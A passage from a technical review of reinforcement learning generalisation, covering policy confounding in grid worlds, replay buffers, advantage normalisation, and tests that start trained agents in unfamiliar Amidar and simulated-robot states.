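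| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in two of the deterministic games, but its scores collapsed in all five games with sticky actions. The Brute can only memorise, so this is evidence about the games more than about neural networks. DQN's steady scores don't prove that it avoided memorising, because the agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them. The scores therefore don't show how a DQN agent trained in the deterministic games would have coped with a disturbance.

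Machado and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison by Hausknecht and Stone that comes closer to such a test. The comparison used networks evolved to play 61 games. Networks from the deterministic games played much worse under mild randomness. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when conditions varied. Sticky actions have since become common practice, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns them on by default.

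### PPO, DQN and the size of the buffer

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in three grid worlds, with ten random seeds for each result. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 units. During training, the researchers regularly tested each agent in both its usual environment and an altered version that forced it off its usual path.

The Frozen T-Maze was one of the three. In Key2Door, the agent has to pick up a key near the left end of a corridor and open a door at the right end. It sees its location, but not whether it has the key. In training it always starts at the left, so it already has the key when it gets near the door. In the test it starts one cell from the right end, without the key.

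Diversion is a grid with two rows and seven columns. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore which row it is in. In the test, an obstacle forces the agent into the bottom row. The agent observes both its row and its column, so the failure doesn't depend on memory.

PPO showed the same pattern in all three. At first, its return rose in both the normal and the altered environment. Once the agent had committed to one way of doing the task, its return fell in the altered environment but stayed good in the normal one. These runs included a small entropy bonus, which was evidently not enough to prevent the failure.

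DQN remained close to optimal in both versions long after its policy had converged. It scored slightly lower in the altered environments, but only because the shortest route there is longer and each step lowers the score by 0.1. Its success shows that an agent can pass the ice test with a stack of past observations as its memory.

PPO and DQN differ in many ways besides the age of their data, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause. Changing only the size of DQN's replay buffer is a better test. DQN handled the ice when the buffer held the last 100,000 experiences, but when it held only the last 10,000, DQN's performance on the ice declined in the same way as PPO's. The smaller buffer also lowered DQN's performance in the other two environments.

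The exploration schedule helps explain the difference. DQN's rate of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps. From step 30,000, the smaller buffer therefore contained no exploratory actions. The larger one still held all 20,000 exploratory steps at step 100,000, where they made up a fifth of the data.

### When random actions help

Random actions can also keep the data varied. When Suau and colleagues kept DQN's exploration rate from falling below 0.1, the agent coped with the ice even with the small buffer. PPO has no such rate to adjust, so they made the environment replace 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. PPO's performance on the ice then no longer declined after its policy converged. Both changes also helped in Diversion.

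Neither solved Key2Door. A likely reason is that random actions almost never bring the agent near the door without the key, which is the situation it needs to see. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) estimates that in a similar corridor with two possible actions, an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the last location. Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones gives roughly the same 90% rate, because half of the random actions will be the best one anyway.

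In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent can switch paths with just two moves up or down. In Key2Door, the agent has to miss the key and then travel the length of the corridor while its policy keeps sending it back. The same amount of randomness can therefore break one correlation and leave another almost intact. More noise would eventually help, but it can also change which policy is best. On a path beside a cliff, for example, an agent that often slips should walk further from the edge.

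### Swapping the signal

An agent that scores low on the ice might be ignoring the signal, or the strange sequence of locations might have confused it in some other way. The score alone doesn't show which, so Suau and colleagues tested PPO's use of the signal directly.

They took the stack of ten observations that the agent receives at a given location and made a copy in which they changed only the signal, from green to purple. They fed both versions to the policy network and compared the two sets of action probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

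KL = Σ π(a | original) log [π(a | original) / π(a | swapped)]

The sum is over the available actions. The divergence is zero if the swap leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the probabilities before and after the swap become more different. Suppose that with the green signal, the network gives "up" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three actions 0.01. If the swap exchanges the probabilities of "up" and "down", the divergence is about 4.4 with natural logarithms.

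The test gave a map of the maze at four points in training:

| Training steps | Effect of swapping the signal |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Almost none anywhere, with values around one in a million |
| 10,000 | Strong at the top right, near the goals |
| 30,000 | Weaker at the top right, stronger at the start |
| 100,000 | None at the top right, strong at the start |

At 10,000 steps, the agent checked the signal where it had to choose between the goals. By 100,000 steps, it used the signal only for its first move and then went by its location. This is a case of forgetting, because the agent had earlier learned to use the signal near the goals. Its scores on the ice also rose and then fell, which is consistent with this sequence.

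This is good evidence about the representation because the two inputs differ only in the signal, so any difference in the output must come from it. If the output is the same, the network's choice at that location does not depend on the signal, even though the signal is still in its input. The test is an intervention, since the researchers created a combination of signal and location that the settled policy never produces.

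The evidence has two limits. The signal might still be present in the network's inner layers without affecting the output, which researchers could test by training a small classifier to recover it from the network's features. The divergence can also be small because the location already pushes the probability of "up" to almost 1, where a weak influence from the signal hardly changes it. In either case, the settled agent still acts on its location even when the signal contradicts it.

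### Reruns and evidence from larger tasks

Suau and colleagues designed the three grid worlds to expose the problem, and they say the extent of the problem in more realistic settings was beyond the scope of their paper. They argue that it should be taken seriously because standard algorithms failed on such simple tasks. The experiments show that policy confounding can happen and that the variety of the data affects it, but not how common it is.

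Suau, the original paper's first author, reran the three environments in 2025 with ten new seeds. This is the closest thing to a replication, but it is not independent. The rerun repeated the signal-swap test on a PPO agent trained on action values instead of advantages, and averaged the result over 100 episodes. After 100,000 steps, the agent again ignored the signal almost everywhere except at the start. Its routes had also become steadily more predictable, and it always took the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one.

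The same paper challenges part of the original explanation. Suau suggests that PPO failed in 2024 because most versions of it rescale the advantages in each batch. Agents trained on advantages without this rescaling did much better on the altered environments, so on-policy data alone are not enough to cause the failure. However, the successful agent in the Frozen T-Maze kept using a variety of routes, so its data never became as narrow. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent could keep using the signal after settling on two separate paths. Larger batches helped agents trained on action values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

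Weltevrede and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the agent explores at the start of each episode.

Drone racing provides evidence from a more realistic task. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, found that PPO policies trained on a single racetrack "effectively memorize a single trajectory" and completed none of the unseen tracks. When the researchers added a gate along the path that the drone already flew, it crashed, even though it hardly needed to change course. A policy trained on many tracks at once succeeded on 69.8% of the unseen tracks but flew about 15% slower than the single-track policies.

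The extra gate is the part of this study most like the ice, since a small change drastically affected an expert policy. But the gate also gave the policy an observation it had never received, and the unseen tracks were new environments. A closer equivalent of the ice test would keep the same track and start the drone off its usual line.

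## Key2Door: training on advantages instead of action values

PPO failed in all three of Suau and colleagues' grid worlds, even though it trains on advantages. In a 2025 paper, Suau attributes the failure to the rescaling of those advantages and argues that, without rescaling, they protect an agent from policy confounding. The argument is easiest to follow in Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key before going to the door.

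The state has two parts, the agent's location L and a variable X that is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. Location 6 is next to the door. An agent with the key should move right from there and collect a reward of 1, while an agent without the key should turn back and fetch it. An agent that reads only its location has to do the same thing in both cases. This barely reduces its reward in training, where it nearly always has the key by the time it reaches location 6. The test starts the agent beside the door without the key, where it moves right as it did in training and earns nothing.

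PPO is a policy gradient algorithm. After the agent takes action a in state s, such an algorithm changes the network's parameters by an amount proportional to

weight × ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Training multiplies this gradient by a weight, which can be the action value Q(s, a) or the advantage. A positive weight makes the action more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The action value of moving right with the key is always 1, but the advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more likely to make that move.

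### Why common actions have small advantages

Suau defines the advantage relative to a representation Φ, which may leave out part of the state. If Φ keeps only the location, it puts four state-action pairs together at location 6: moving left or right, with or without the key. The value of the group is the average of their action values, weighted by how often each pair occurs under the policy:

V(Φ(s)) = Σ P(s′, a′ | Φ(s)) · Q(s′, a′)

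Now take one pair (s, a) out of the sum. Let P be its probability given the representation, and let Q̃ be the weighted average action value of the other pairs. Then

V(Φ(s)) = P · Q(s, a) + (1 − P) · Q̃

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)) = (1 − P) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

The identity holds for any number compared with an average that includes it. A pair that makes up nearly all of the agent's experience at a location has an advantage close to zero, because the average nearly equals its own action value. For a rare pair, 1 − P is close to 1, so the advantage is almost the full difference between its action value and that of the alternatives.

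### The numbers at location 6

Suau calculated the advantages for five policies, which take the best action in each state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9.

| Probability of best action | Visits with key | Right, with key | Right, no key | Left, with key | Left, no key |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 | −0.033 | −0.657 |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 0.118 | −0.882 | −0.043 | −0.608 |
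| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 | −0.055 | −0.456 |
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 0.015 | −0.985 | −0.051 | −0.321 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 | −0.044 | −0.235 |

We can check the first row from the action values. With the key, moving right is worth 1 and moving left 0.662. Without it, moving right is worth 0 and moving left 0.038. The value of location 6 is therefore

0.832 × (1 + 0.662)/2 + 0.168 × (0 + 0.038)/2 ≈ 0.695

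Moving right has an advantage of 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 with the key and 0 − 0.695 = −0.695 without it. The identity gives the same result for moving right with the key. This pair makes up 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of the experience at location 6, and the other three pairs have an average value of 0.477, so its advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.584 × 0.523 ≈ 0.305.

By the last row, this advantage has fallen to 0.006. The factor 1 − P shrinks roughly sixfold. The other factor, the difference from the alternatives, shrinks about ninefold because a skilled agent that steps left by mistake soon comes back, so even the mistake is worth 0.95. Meanwhile, the advantage of moving right without the key has grown in magnitude to −0.994, about 166 times the size of the advantage with the key. This doesn't fully offset the drop in visits without the key, from one in six to fewer than one in a thousand.

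The table combines a policy that uses the key with a value estimate that ignores it. Turning back when the agent lacks the key therefore has a negative advantage in every row, even though it is the right action.

### The same average update from different samples

Replacing action values with advantages does not change the average update. The advantage subtracts a quantity that doesn't depend on the action, called a baseline, and the probabilities of all actions in a state always add up to 1. The baseline's average contribution is therefore proportional to

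Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

With unlimited data, an agent would learn the same thing whether its updates were weighted by advantages or by action values. (For PPO this is exact only for the first step on each batch, because after that clipping treats positive and negative weights differently.) Any benefit from using advantages therefore has to come from the fact that real training uses finite samples.

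The first row of the table illustrates the difference. Suppose the network can adjust its preference for moving right separately for when the agent has the key and when it doesn't. Each number below is the change in this preference, in log-odds, from one sampled action, before multiplying by the learning rate. A positive number makes moving right more likely.

| At location 6 | Sampled action | Using action values | Using advantages |
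|---|---|---:|---:|
| With key | Right | +0.5000 | +0.1525 |
| With key | Left | −0.3310 | +0.0165 |
| With key | Average | +0.0845 | +0.0845 |
| No key | Right | 0 | −0.3475 |
| No key | Left | −0.0190 | +0.3285 |
| No key | Average | −0.0095 | −0.0095 |

Action values are never negative here, so an update never makes the sampled action less likely. An agent with the key that happens to move left a few times in a row becomes more inclined to move left. With advantages, sampling either action makes the agent more inclined to move right.

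Without the key, the advantages produce much larger updates, but the updates for the two actions push the policy in opposite directions. The baseline of 0.695 is far above what either action can earn, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat whichever one it tried. The large negative advantage of moving right therefore keeps the agent from settling on one action too early more reliably than it teaches the agent to turn back.

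In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses between a few options in a single state. They compared two baselines that made the updates equally noisy. With the lower baseline, some runs settled permanently on the second-best of three options, while with the higher one all 15 runs found the best. In a simpler problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse option, depending on the step size. The researchers attribute these failures to on-policy sampling, because a bad update leads to worse data, which leads to more bad updates. Their proofs of failure apply to natural policy gradient, a variant that makes especially large updates after unlikely actions, but they saw similar behaviour with ordinary policy gradient.

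*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proved that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy when the baseline is the state's value. The baseline works by making updates less aggressive, so the agent keeps sampling every action. The paper's extension to problems with many states assumes that an episode can start in any state. Key2Door violates this assumption in training because no episode starts at location 6 without the key.

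Training on advantages might therefore help Suau's agents either by increasing the influence of the rare visits without the key, as Suau proposes, or by keeping the policy varied for longer, so that such visits stay more common.

### Results with PPO and REINFORCE

Suau trained some agents on action values and others on advantages, using PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient algorithm without clipping. In all three grid worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the normal and the altered environments, while those trained on action values did poorly in the altered ones. REINFORCE gave similar results, so the difference does not depend on PPO's clipping.

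Suau also ran versions of the signal-swap test in the other two environments. In Key2Door, the test compared the action probabilities at each location with and without the key. Agents trained on advantages relied on the key more than those trained on action values. In Diversion, an agent trained on action values had learned to ignore its row after 10,000 steps, while one trained on advantages still used it.

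If sampling noise is the problem, larger batches should help agents trained on action values, because the average over a larger batch is closer to the exact update. Larger batches helped in Key2Door and Diversion but hardly at all in the Frozen T-Maze, which suggests either that the batches were still too small or that sampling noise isn't the main problem there. Once the agent's two paths are fully separate, a larger batch only adds more trips along those same paths.

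Training on advantages has the same limitation, because an advantage can't increase the weight of an experience that isn't in the batch. Suau's PPO agents collected 128 steps at a time from each copy of the environment. With fewer than one in a thousand visits to location 6 made without the key, most rounds of collection would contain none of those visits. The successful agent in the Frozen T-Maze also kept varying its routes, which fits the second explanation better than the first. Counting the visits without the key in each agent's training data would help distinguish the two explanations.

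The identity depends on Suau's assumption that the agent estimates action values, Q, from the full state, including the key, and V from the representation alone. This is reasonable when Q comes largely from rewards the agent received, since an agent that tries the door without the key gets 0. If a network given only the location had to estimate both, it would assign moving right a value of 0.832 and an advantage of about 0.14, with or without the key, so the rare failure would carry no special weight.

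Suau also notes that the analysis covers only discrete states and actions. Suau draws no conclusion about tasks more complex than these purpose-built grids, and does not claim that training on advantages guarantees a representation based on true causes.

### What normalisation changes

The rescaling that Suau blames is called normalisation. By default, Stable-Baselines3, the library Suau used, subtracts the mean of each minibatch's advantages and divides by their standard deviation (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*). Agents trained with normalised advantages did poorly in Suau's altered version of Key2Door. Suau attributes this to normalisation removing the advantage's scaling effect on the updates.

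This explanation is only partly right. Dividing every advantage in a minibatch by the same number removes the overall shrinking of advantages as the policy improves. But it leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so an advantage 166 times as large as another is still 166 times as large after the division.

Suppose a minibatch has 32 samples, the size Suau used, all from location 6 under the policy in the table's last row. The agent has the key in every sample and moves right 29 times and left three times. The standard deviation of the advantages is about 0.015, so normalisation changes the advantage of moving right from 0.006 to 0.32 and that of moving left from −0.044 to −3.06. The agent has almost nothing left to learn from these samples, but normalisation makes its updates more than 50 times as large as they would be with the raw advantages.

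Subtracting the mean also reduces the weight of a rare sample relative to the routine ones. Suppose one of the 29 moves is replaced with a move right without the key, whose advantage is −0.994. Before normalisation, that sample outweighs the 28 routine moves to the right combined by about six to one. Afterwards it counts for −5.5 and the routine moves for +5.7 in total, so they nearly cancel out. The rare sample is still the largest in the minibatch, but it is now only 27 times as large as a routine one.

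Normalisation also weakens the entropy bonus, which had a coefficient of 0.01 in Suau's runs. When raw advantages have shrunk to a few hundredths, the bonus can noticeably hold the policy back from becoming deterministic, but it has little effect against normalised advantages with a typical size of 1. Agents with raw advantages may therefore have done better partly because they kept exploring. This could explain some of the harm from normalisation, but not why raw advantages beat raw action values, since the average updates of those two are the same. Suau did not vary the coefficient, so the experiments can't rule this explanation out.

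### Evidence from larger tasks

Suau's account of normalisation requires advantages to shrink during training, but they don't always shrink in larger environments. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) tracked the standard deviation of advantages in simulated robot tasks. The standard deviation fell quickly and then levelled off in some tasks, and rose gradually in others. Normalisation improved PPO's performance on some of these tasks and reduced it on others.

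In *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020), where agents had to reach a given point, normalising advantages was harmful even though they grew later in training. The researchers tested two possible causes, including noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation from small minibatches, but neither fully explained the instability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this kind of noise as one reason why PPO is often more stable with large batches.

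The closest large-scale test of the shrinking explanation comes from language models, where the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, until it had nearly mastered them. The advantages used for the updates grew during training with normalisation but stayed small without it. The model trained without normalisation reached a similar training score but did better on mathematics competition problems it had not trained on.

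The benefit was only modest when Qi and colleagues used about 40,000 problems, probably because the model was still far from mastering them. This fits the idea that normalisation harms a nearly converged policy most. But new mathematics problems test generalisation to new tasks rather than to new paths through a familiar task, so the result doesn't show that the model had dropped a variable it needed. *Magistral* (2025), a report on another language model trained to reason, compared two kinds of normalisation with none and found no significant difference in test performance.

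Other researchers have trained the network to predict advantages. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They observed that a state's value depends on how much of the level remains. Two levels of the game Ninja open with equivalent scenes on different backgrounds, but one takes 24 steps and the other 50. A network can learn to predict the value by memorising the backgrounds, and the policy may then depend on them too. The advantage of an action varies much less with the length of the level.

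Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to predict advantages and moved the value estimate to a separate network. On new levels, this agent scored 62% higher than PPO. When the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, the agent did worse on new levels of the four games they tested. This supports predicting advantages, but it doesn't test Suau's claim, because PPO also used advantages to weight its updates.

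A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In a toy task, *Learning Endogenous Representation in Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Estimation* found that estimating advantages directly helped a network ignore variables that the agent's actions can't affect.

In later work on Procgen, *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) added advantage prediction to the policy networks of three algorithms and saw no noticeable change in performance. Giving PPO separate policy and value networks did improve its scores on its own, so part of the earlier gain may have come from the separation. Training the policy network to predict values could even help, but only with large batches of varied data.

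## Amidar and a simulated humanoid: trained agents started in unfamiliar states

The altered Key2Door test starts a trained agent beside the door without the key, where its own policy would almost never take it. Researchers use the same design in much larger environments, starting a trained agent in a state it did not choose and comparing the result with its usual performance. The network doesn't change during the test, so a drop in performance means either that the agent handles the new state badly or that the state is harder.

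Witty and colleagues (2018) started trained agents in unfamiliar states of the Atari game *Amidar*. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), Lan, Zhang and Hsieh did the same with 160 agents that control simulated robots. In both studies, agents coped better if their training had started from more varied states.

### Sorting the states of Amidar

In *Amidar*, the player moves along the lines of a grid and earns a reward the first time it crosses each line segment, which then counts as filled in. Five enemies move along the same grid, and touching one ends the episode. The player always starts in the same place, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable.

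The Amidar board has 88 segments, each filled or unfilled, so there are 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ possible patterns. A player that fills segments one at a time sees at most 89 of these patterns in a level. An agent that repeats nearly the same route therefore trains on a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

Witty and colleagues divide the valid states into on-policy, off-policy and unreachable states. A state is on-policy if the agent reaches it with more than some small probability when it starts as usual and follows its own policy. Off-policy states are the ones it rarely visits.

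They produced rarely visited states in three ways. In the first, the agent played for 100 to 900 steps, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then carried on as usual. In the second, it took over partway through a game from one of four people, who each played 30 games. In the third, it took over from another trained agent, which is useful only if the two agents play differently.

To create the unreachable states, Witty and colleagues built Intervenidar, a version of Amidar that let them change one element and leave the rest the same. They added a segment, filled in up to four segments, moved or removed enemies, or started the player somewhere else.

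They measured the total reward from each test state and also the value error:

value error = v̂(s) − v^π(s)

Here v̂(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, and v^π(s) is the return the agent gets from there. If the network predicts a return of 60 and the agent earns 5, the value error is 55. Total reward alone can be misleading, because even the best policy earns little from some states. A network that correctly predicts a low return there has a value error close to zero.

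### One filled-in segment

The study's main example compares two runs of the same agent, an improved version of DQN. One run starts normally, and the other starts with a single segment already filled in, which puts the player slightly closer to completing the level. The agent's total reward in the second run is about a tenth of its total in the first.

The agent did worst when some segments were already filled in or when the player started in a random place. It mostly stood still, and many episodes ended before it had crossed a single segment.

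To check whether the altered boards were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of alteration and compared its reward with the ordinary agent's reward on the ordinary board.

| Change at the start of the game | Reward of an agent trained with the change |
|---|---:|
| One segment added | 94% |
| Player starts in a random place | 90% |
| One to four segments filled in | 77% |
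| One enemy moved 1–20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

An agent can still earn most of the reward under each of the first four changes, so difficulty can't explain a tenfold loss. The last row is puzzling because removing enemies should make the game easier. But even an agent trained with this change earned very little, so a low score there is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

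The network's value errors were small on the ordinary board and about as likely to be positive as negative. In rarely visited and unreachable states, the network always overestimated the return. The errors were larger in the unreachable states, and the episodes there were shorter.

The value error was also highest in the tests where the agent earned least. This partly follows from how the error is calculated, since it grows whenever the actual return falls and the estimate stays the same. More informatively, the estimates did not fall with the agent's performance, so anyone monitoring them would have had no warning that the agent was about to fail.

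### Longer training, smaller networks and random openings

Witty and colleagues tried three ways of training an agent to cope better with unfamiliar states. First, they varied the length of training, saving copies of the network after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. The reward levelled off at about 50 million. Longer training raised the reward on the ordinary board, but the earlier copies did slightly better on the altered ones. This fits the idea that more experience of the same kind doesn't fill gaps in coverage, although the earlier and later copies had also trained on different mixes of states.

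The second was to shrink the network, in the hope that a smaller one would memorise less. The improvements were again modest. Halving the fully connected layers, which turn the image features into action values, helped most. Removing one of the three convolutional layers, which extract those features from the screen, also helped, especially when the enemies had changed.

The third change had a much larger effect. The agent began every training episode with 30 or 50 random actions. With 50, its total reward nearly doubled when it took over from people and on all the unreachable boards, and it did better than the ordinary agent in every test. When one enemy had moved, it came close to an agent trained on that exact change. But where the ordinary agent had lost nine-tenths of its reward, doubling the remainder would still leave a large loss.

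These random openings move the player only a little, since a random walk of 50 steps typically ends about seven steps from where it began. But the enemies also move 50 steps along their timetable. A fixed sequence of moves that avoids them from the usual start may then run into them, so the agent has more reason to learn where they are. This could explain why the openings helped even with boards the agent could never have reached. Weltevrede and colleagues later based their training method on the same idea.

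### A relay race between simulated robots

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh started from the requirement that a self-driving system should be able to continue from any state a competent driver can handle. It may have to take over from a person mid-journey, with the car in a position the system would not have chosen.

They call such a state controllable, meaning that it lies on at least one trajectory with a high return. To find controllable states, they used other trained agents, which they call strangers. Their test, relay evaluation, has four steps:

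1. A stranger plays 200 episodes, and the researchers keep the 100 with the highest returns.
2. They pick five states from each of these episodes, leaving enough time for another agent to continue.
3. The agent under test takes over in each state and controls the robot for up to 500 steps.
4. The attempt counts as a failure if the simulator ends the episode early, usually because the robot has fallen.

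The robots were the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and Humanoid, which has two legs and a full upper body. For each robot, Lan and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC, unrelated to the coverage score SACo) and TD3 are both off-policy and use a replay buffer. SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. The other two algorithms were PPO and a version of PPO designed to withstand small disturbances in its observations.

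The table shows how often agents fell after taking over from a stranger trained with the same algorithm. The reference rates in brackets show how often the strangers themselves fell when they continued from the same states.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.92%) | 60.5% (0.62%) | 81.6% (3.9%) | 77.0% (0.12%) |
| Walker2d | 26.9% (0.78%) | 36.9% (0.31%) | 70.1% (0.00%) | 76.2% (0.64%) |
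| Hopper | 32.6% (0.37%) | 19.8% (0.53%) | 56.5% (0.85%) | 39.5% (0.01%) |
| Ant | 2.7% (0.63%) | 10.0% (1.1%) | 3.5% (1.0%) | 3.8% (1.3%) |

The low reference rates show that the states were manageable. Agents trained with the same algorithm in the same environment had settled on different ways of running. Lan and colleagues mapped the states visited by six Humanoid agents, two from each of three algorithms, in two dimensions and found almost no overlap. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so nearest-neighbour distances between the original states would be stronger evidence.

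SAC did better than PPO on every robot, as we would expect if older data and more varied actions protect an agent. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the SAC agents trained for three million steps while the PPO agents trained for one million. SAC's results also varied widely, and the standard deviation of its Humanoid failure rate was 33.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average. The PPO agents made robust to disturbed observations still failed more often than SAC on all four robots, so this robustness did not make up for less varied experience.

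### How the robots fell

The falls usually came soon after the takeover. When one SAC agent took over a Humanoid from another, the robot fell within 500 steps in 38% of cases, within 100 steps in 31%, and within 50 steps in 21%. Each agent kept the robot's upper body in its own characteristic posture, so an agent that took over had to move the body out of the previous agent's posture and into its own without losing balance.

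The simulator's definition of a fall might have been too strict, ending episodes in which the agent could have recovered. Lan and colleagues therefore let the agents continue after a fall and counted a failure only if the return over the 500 steps was below 500 (a typical return was about 2,800). SAC agents still failed on 31% of the states from other SAC agents, so the agents could rarely recover from a fall.

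The failure rate also depends on the strangers, so it isn't a fixed property of the agent under test. In another test, the strangers were the ten best of 40 SAC agents trained with random settings, such as learning rate and network size. The ordinary SAC agents failed on only 16.6% of the Humanoid states from these strangers. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of the strangers were easier to take over from because they ran more slowly.

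Unlike the *Amidar* network's value estimates, SAC's gave some warning. On Humanoid states from other SAC agents, the average action value was 103 where the agent went on to fail and 305 where it succeeded, compared with 590 on its own states. The estimates were too low where it succeeded, since its return there was almost as high as the other agents'. But they were low enough in unfamiliar states to help identify them, and the training method that Lan and colleagues proposed uses this.

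### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so its own past contains many states that it no longer visits. Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA) stores some of these states and sends the agent back to them. Lan and colleagues added it to SAC. Each round of training works as follows:

1. With a probability of about 10%, the episode starts from the robot's normal starting position and lasts up to 1,000 steps.
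2. Otherwise, the algorithm picks five candidates at random from the store and starts from the one with the lowest action value, Q(s, π(s)). This run lasts at most 100 steps.
3. The algorithm adds the new experience to the replay buffer.
4. It scores each state the agent visited by adding up the next 50 rewards, and stores the states whose scores are in the top 75% for the latest stretch of training.
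5. It updates the action values and the policy on samples from the replay buffer, as SAC normally does.

The score filters out states in which the robot is already falling. It covers only the next 50 steps because a random action may ruin a run that began well, and the early states of that run are still worth keeping. The entry threshold, which is the score a state needs to enter the store, rises as the agent improves. An old state can then become a candidate only if its score is at least ω_max/γ, where ω_max is the highest entry threshold so far and γ (not the discount factor here) sets how far below ω_max the score may be.

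Nine in ten episodes start from stored states, but these last at most 100 steps, compared with 1,000 for episodes from the normal start. If no episode ends early, those from stored states supply just under half of the agent's experience (0.9 × 100 = 90 steps for every 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 steps from the normal start).

When agents started in states taken from SAC strangers, STA reduced the failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8% on Humanoid and from 32.6% to 9.8% on Hopper. Failures from the normal start also fell, slightly on Humanoid and from 5.8% to 0.4% on Hopper. STA agents kept a posture of their own, so they had become better at returning to their own way of running from another agent's, rather than learning to imitate many ways of running.

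### Starts borrowed from other agents

Lan and colleagues compared STA with a more direct method, which trains extra SAC agents and uses states from their best episodes as starting points. These agents were separate from the strangers in the final test. The next table gives the failure rates with different numbers of extra agents.

| Test states | SAC | 1 extra agent | 16 extra agents | STA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
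| Humanoid, SAC strangers | 38.0% | 55.7% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Humanoid, robust PPO strangers | 83.8% | 90.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |
| Walker2d, SAC strangers | 26.9% | 28.6% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper, SAC strangers | 32.6% | 19.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

Adding one extra agent made things worse on Humanoid. Lan and colleagues suggest that the new agent overfitted to the extra agent's trajectories. About nine in ten of the new agent's episodes started from the extra agent's states, so training had mostly replaced one narrow set of starts with another. But the results varied a lot between runs, and one extra agent helped on Hopper, so chance may account for part of the increase.

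Adding more extra agents reduced the failures, although going beyond eight didn't help further on Humanoid. Sixteen extra agents were more effective than STA on Hopper, probably because a one-legged robot has few ways to hop and the extra agents had found most of them. They were less effective than STA on Humanoid, which can run in many more ways. They also multiplied the training time by 17, since each needed its own full training run.

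How starting states are chosen matters as much as where they come from. When STA picked stored states at random, it failed on 19.7% of the Humanoid states from SAC strangers, a higher rate than the method with 16 extra agents. Picking the lowest-valued of two candidates reduced STA's failure rate to 8.5%, and picking the lowest of five reduced it to 5.8%. The method with extra agents always picked at random, so it might also have improved with a better choice of starting states.

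The Hopper result depends heavily on how many low-scoring states the algorithm accepts. The failure rate ranged from 9.8% to 23.6% across different values of γ, and Lan and colleagues reported the best setting. They compared the settings on the same strangers they used for the main results, so the improvement might be somewhat smaller with new strangers.

STA also helped much more than keeping old data. When Lan and colleagues gave SAC an unlimited replay buffer, failures fell only from 38.0% to 34.1% on Humanoid and rose from 26.9% to 41.3% on Walker2d. In the Frozen T-Maze, however, a larger buffer was enough for DQN to cope with the ice. This may be because a buffer keeps old states with the actions that an older, weaker policy took there. Knowing which goal gives the reward is useful whatever policy collected the data, but regaining balance takes a series of precise movements, and old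 data may contain few good examples. STA puts the current policy back in the old state, so the agent can learn where its current actions lead.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Seeds*, separated the effects of old states and old actions in language models, where a state is a prompt with a partly written answer. They truncated answers from a slightly earlier version of the model and had the current model finish them. With ordinary on-policy training, the model scored 48.6 on a programming benchmark. Restarting from old partial answers raised the score to 52.2 when training used only the new continuation, but to only 50.2 when it also used the old text, so the old states helped and training on the old actions reduced the benefit.

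STA requires a simulator that can be reset to any stored state, and a physical robot usually can't be reset this way. The random openings in *Amidar* don't require such resets, but they reach only states near the start.

### Do these failures come from the representation?

An agent could fail from an unfamiliar start for reasons other than a variable missing from its representation. The network may retain all the relevant information but respond poorly because the state is unlike its training data. It may also never have learned the movements the state requires. The *Amidar* and robot results suggest different causes.

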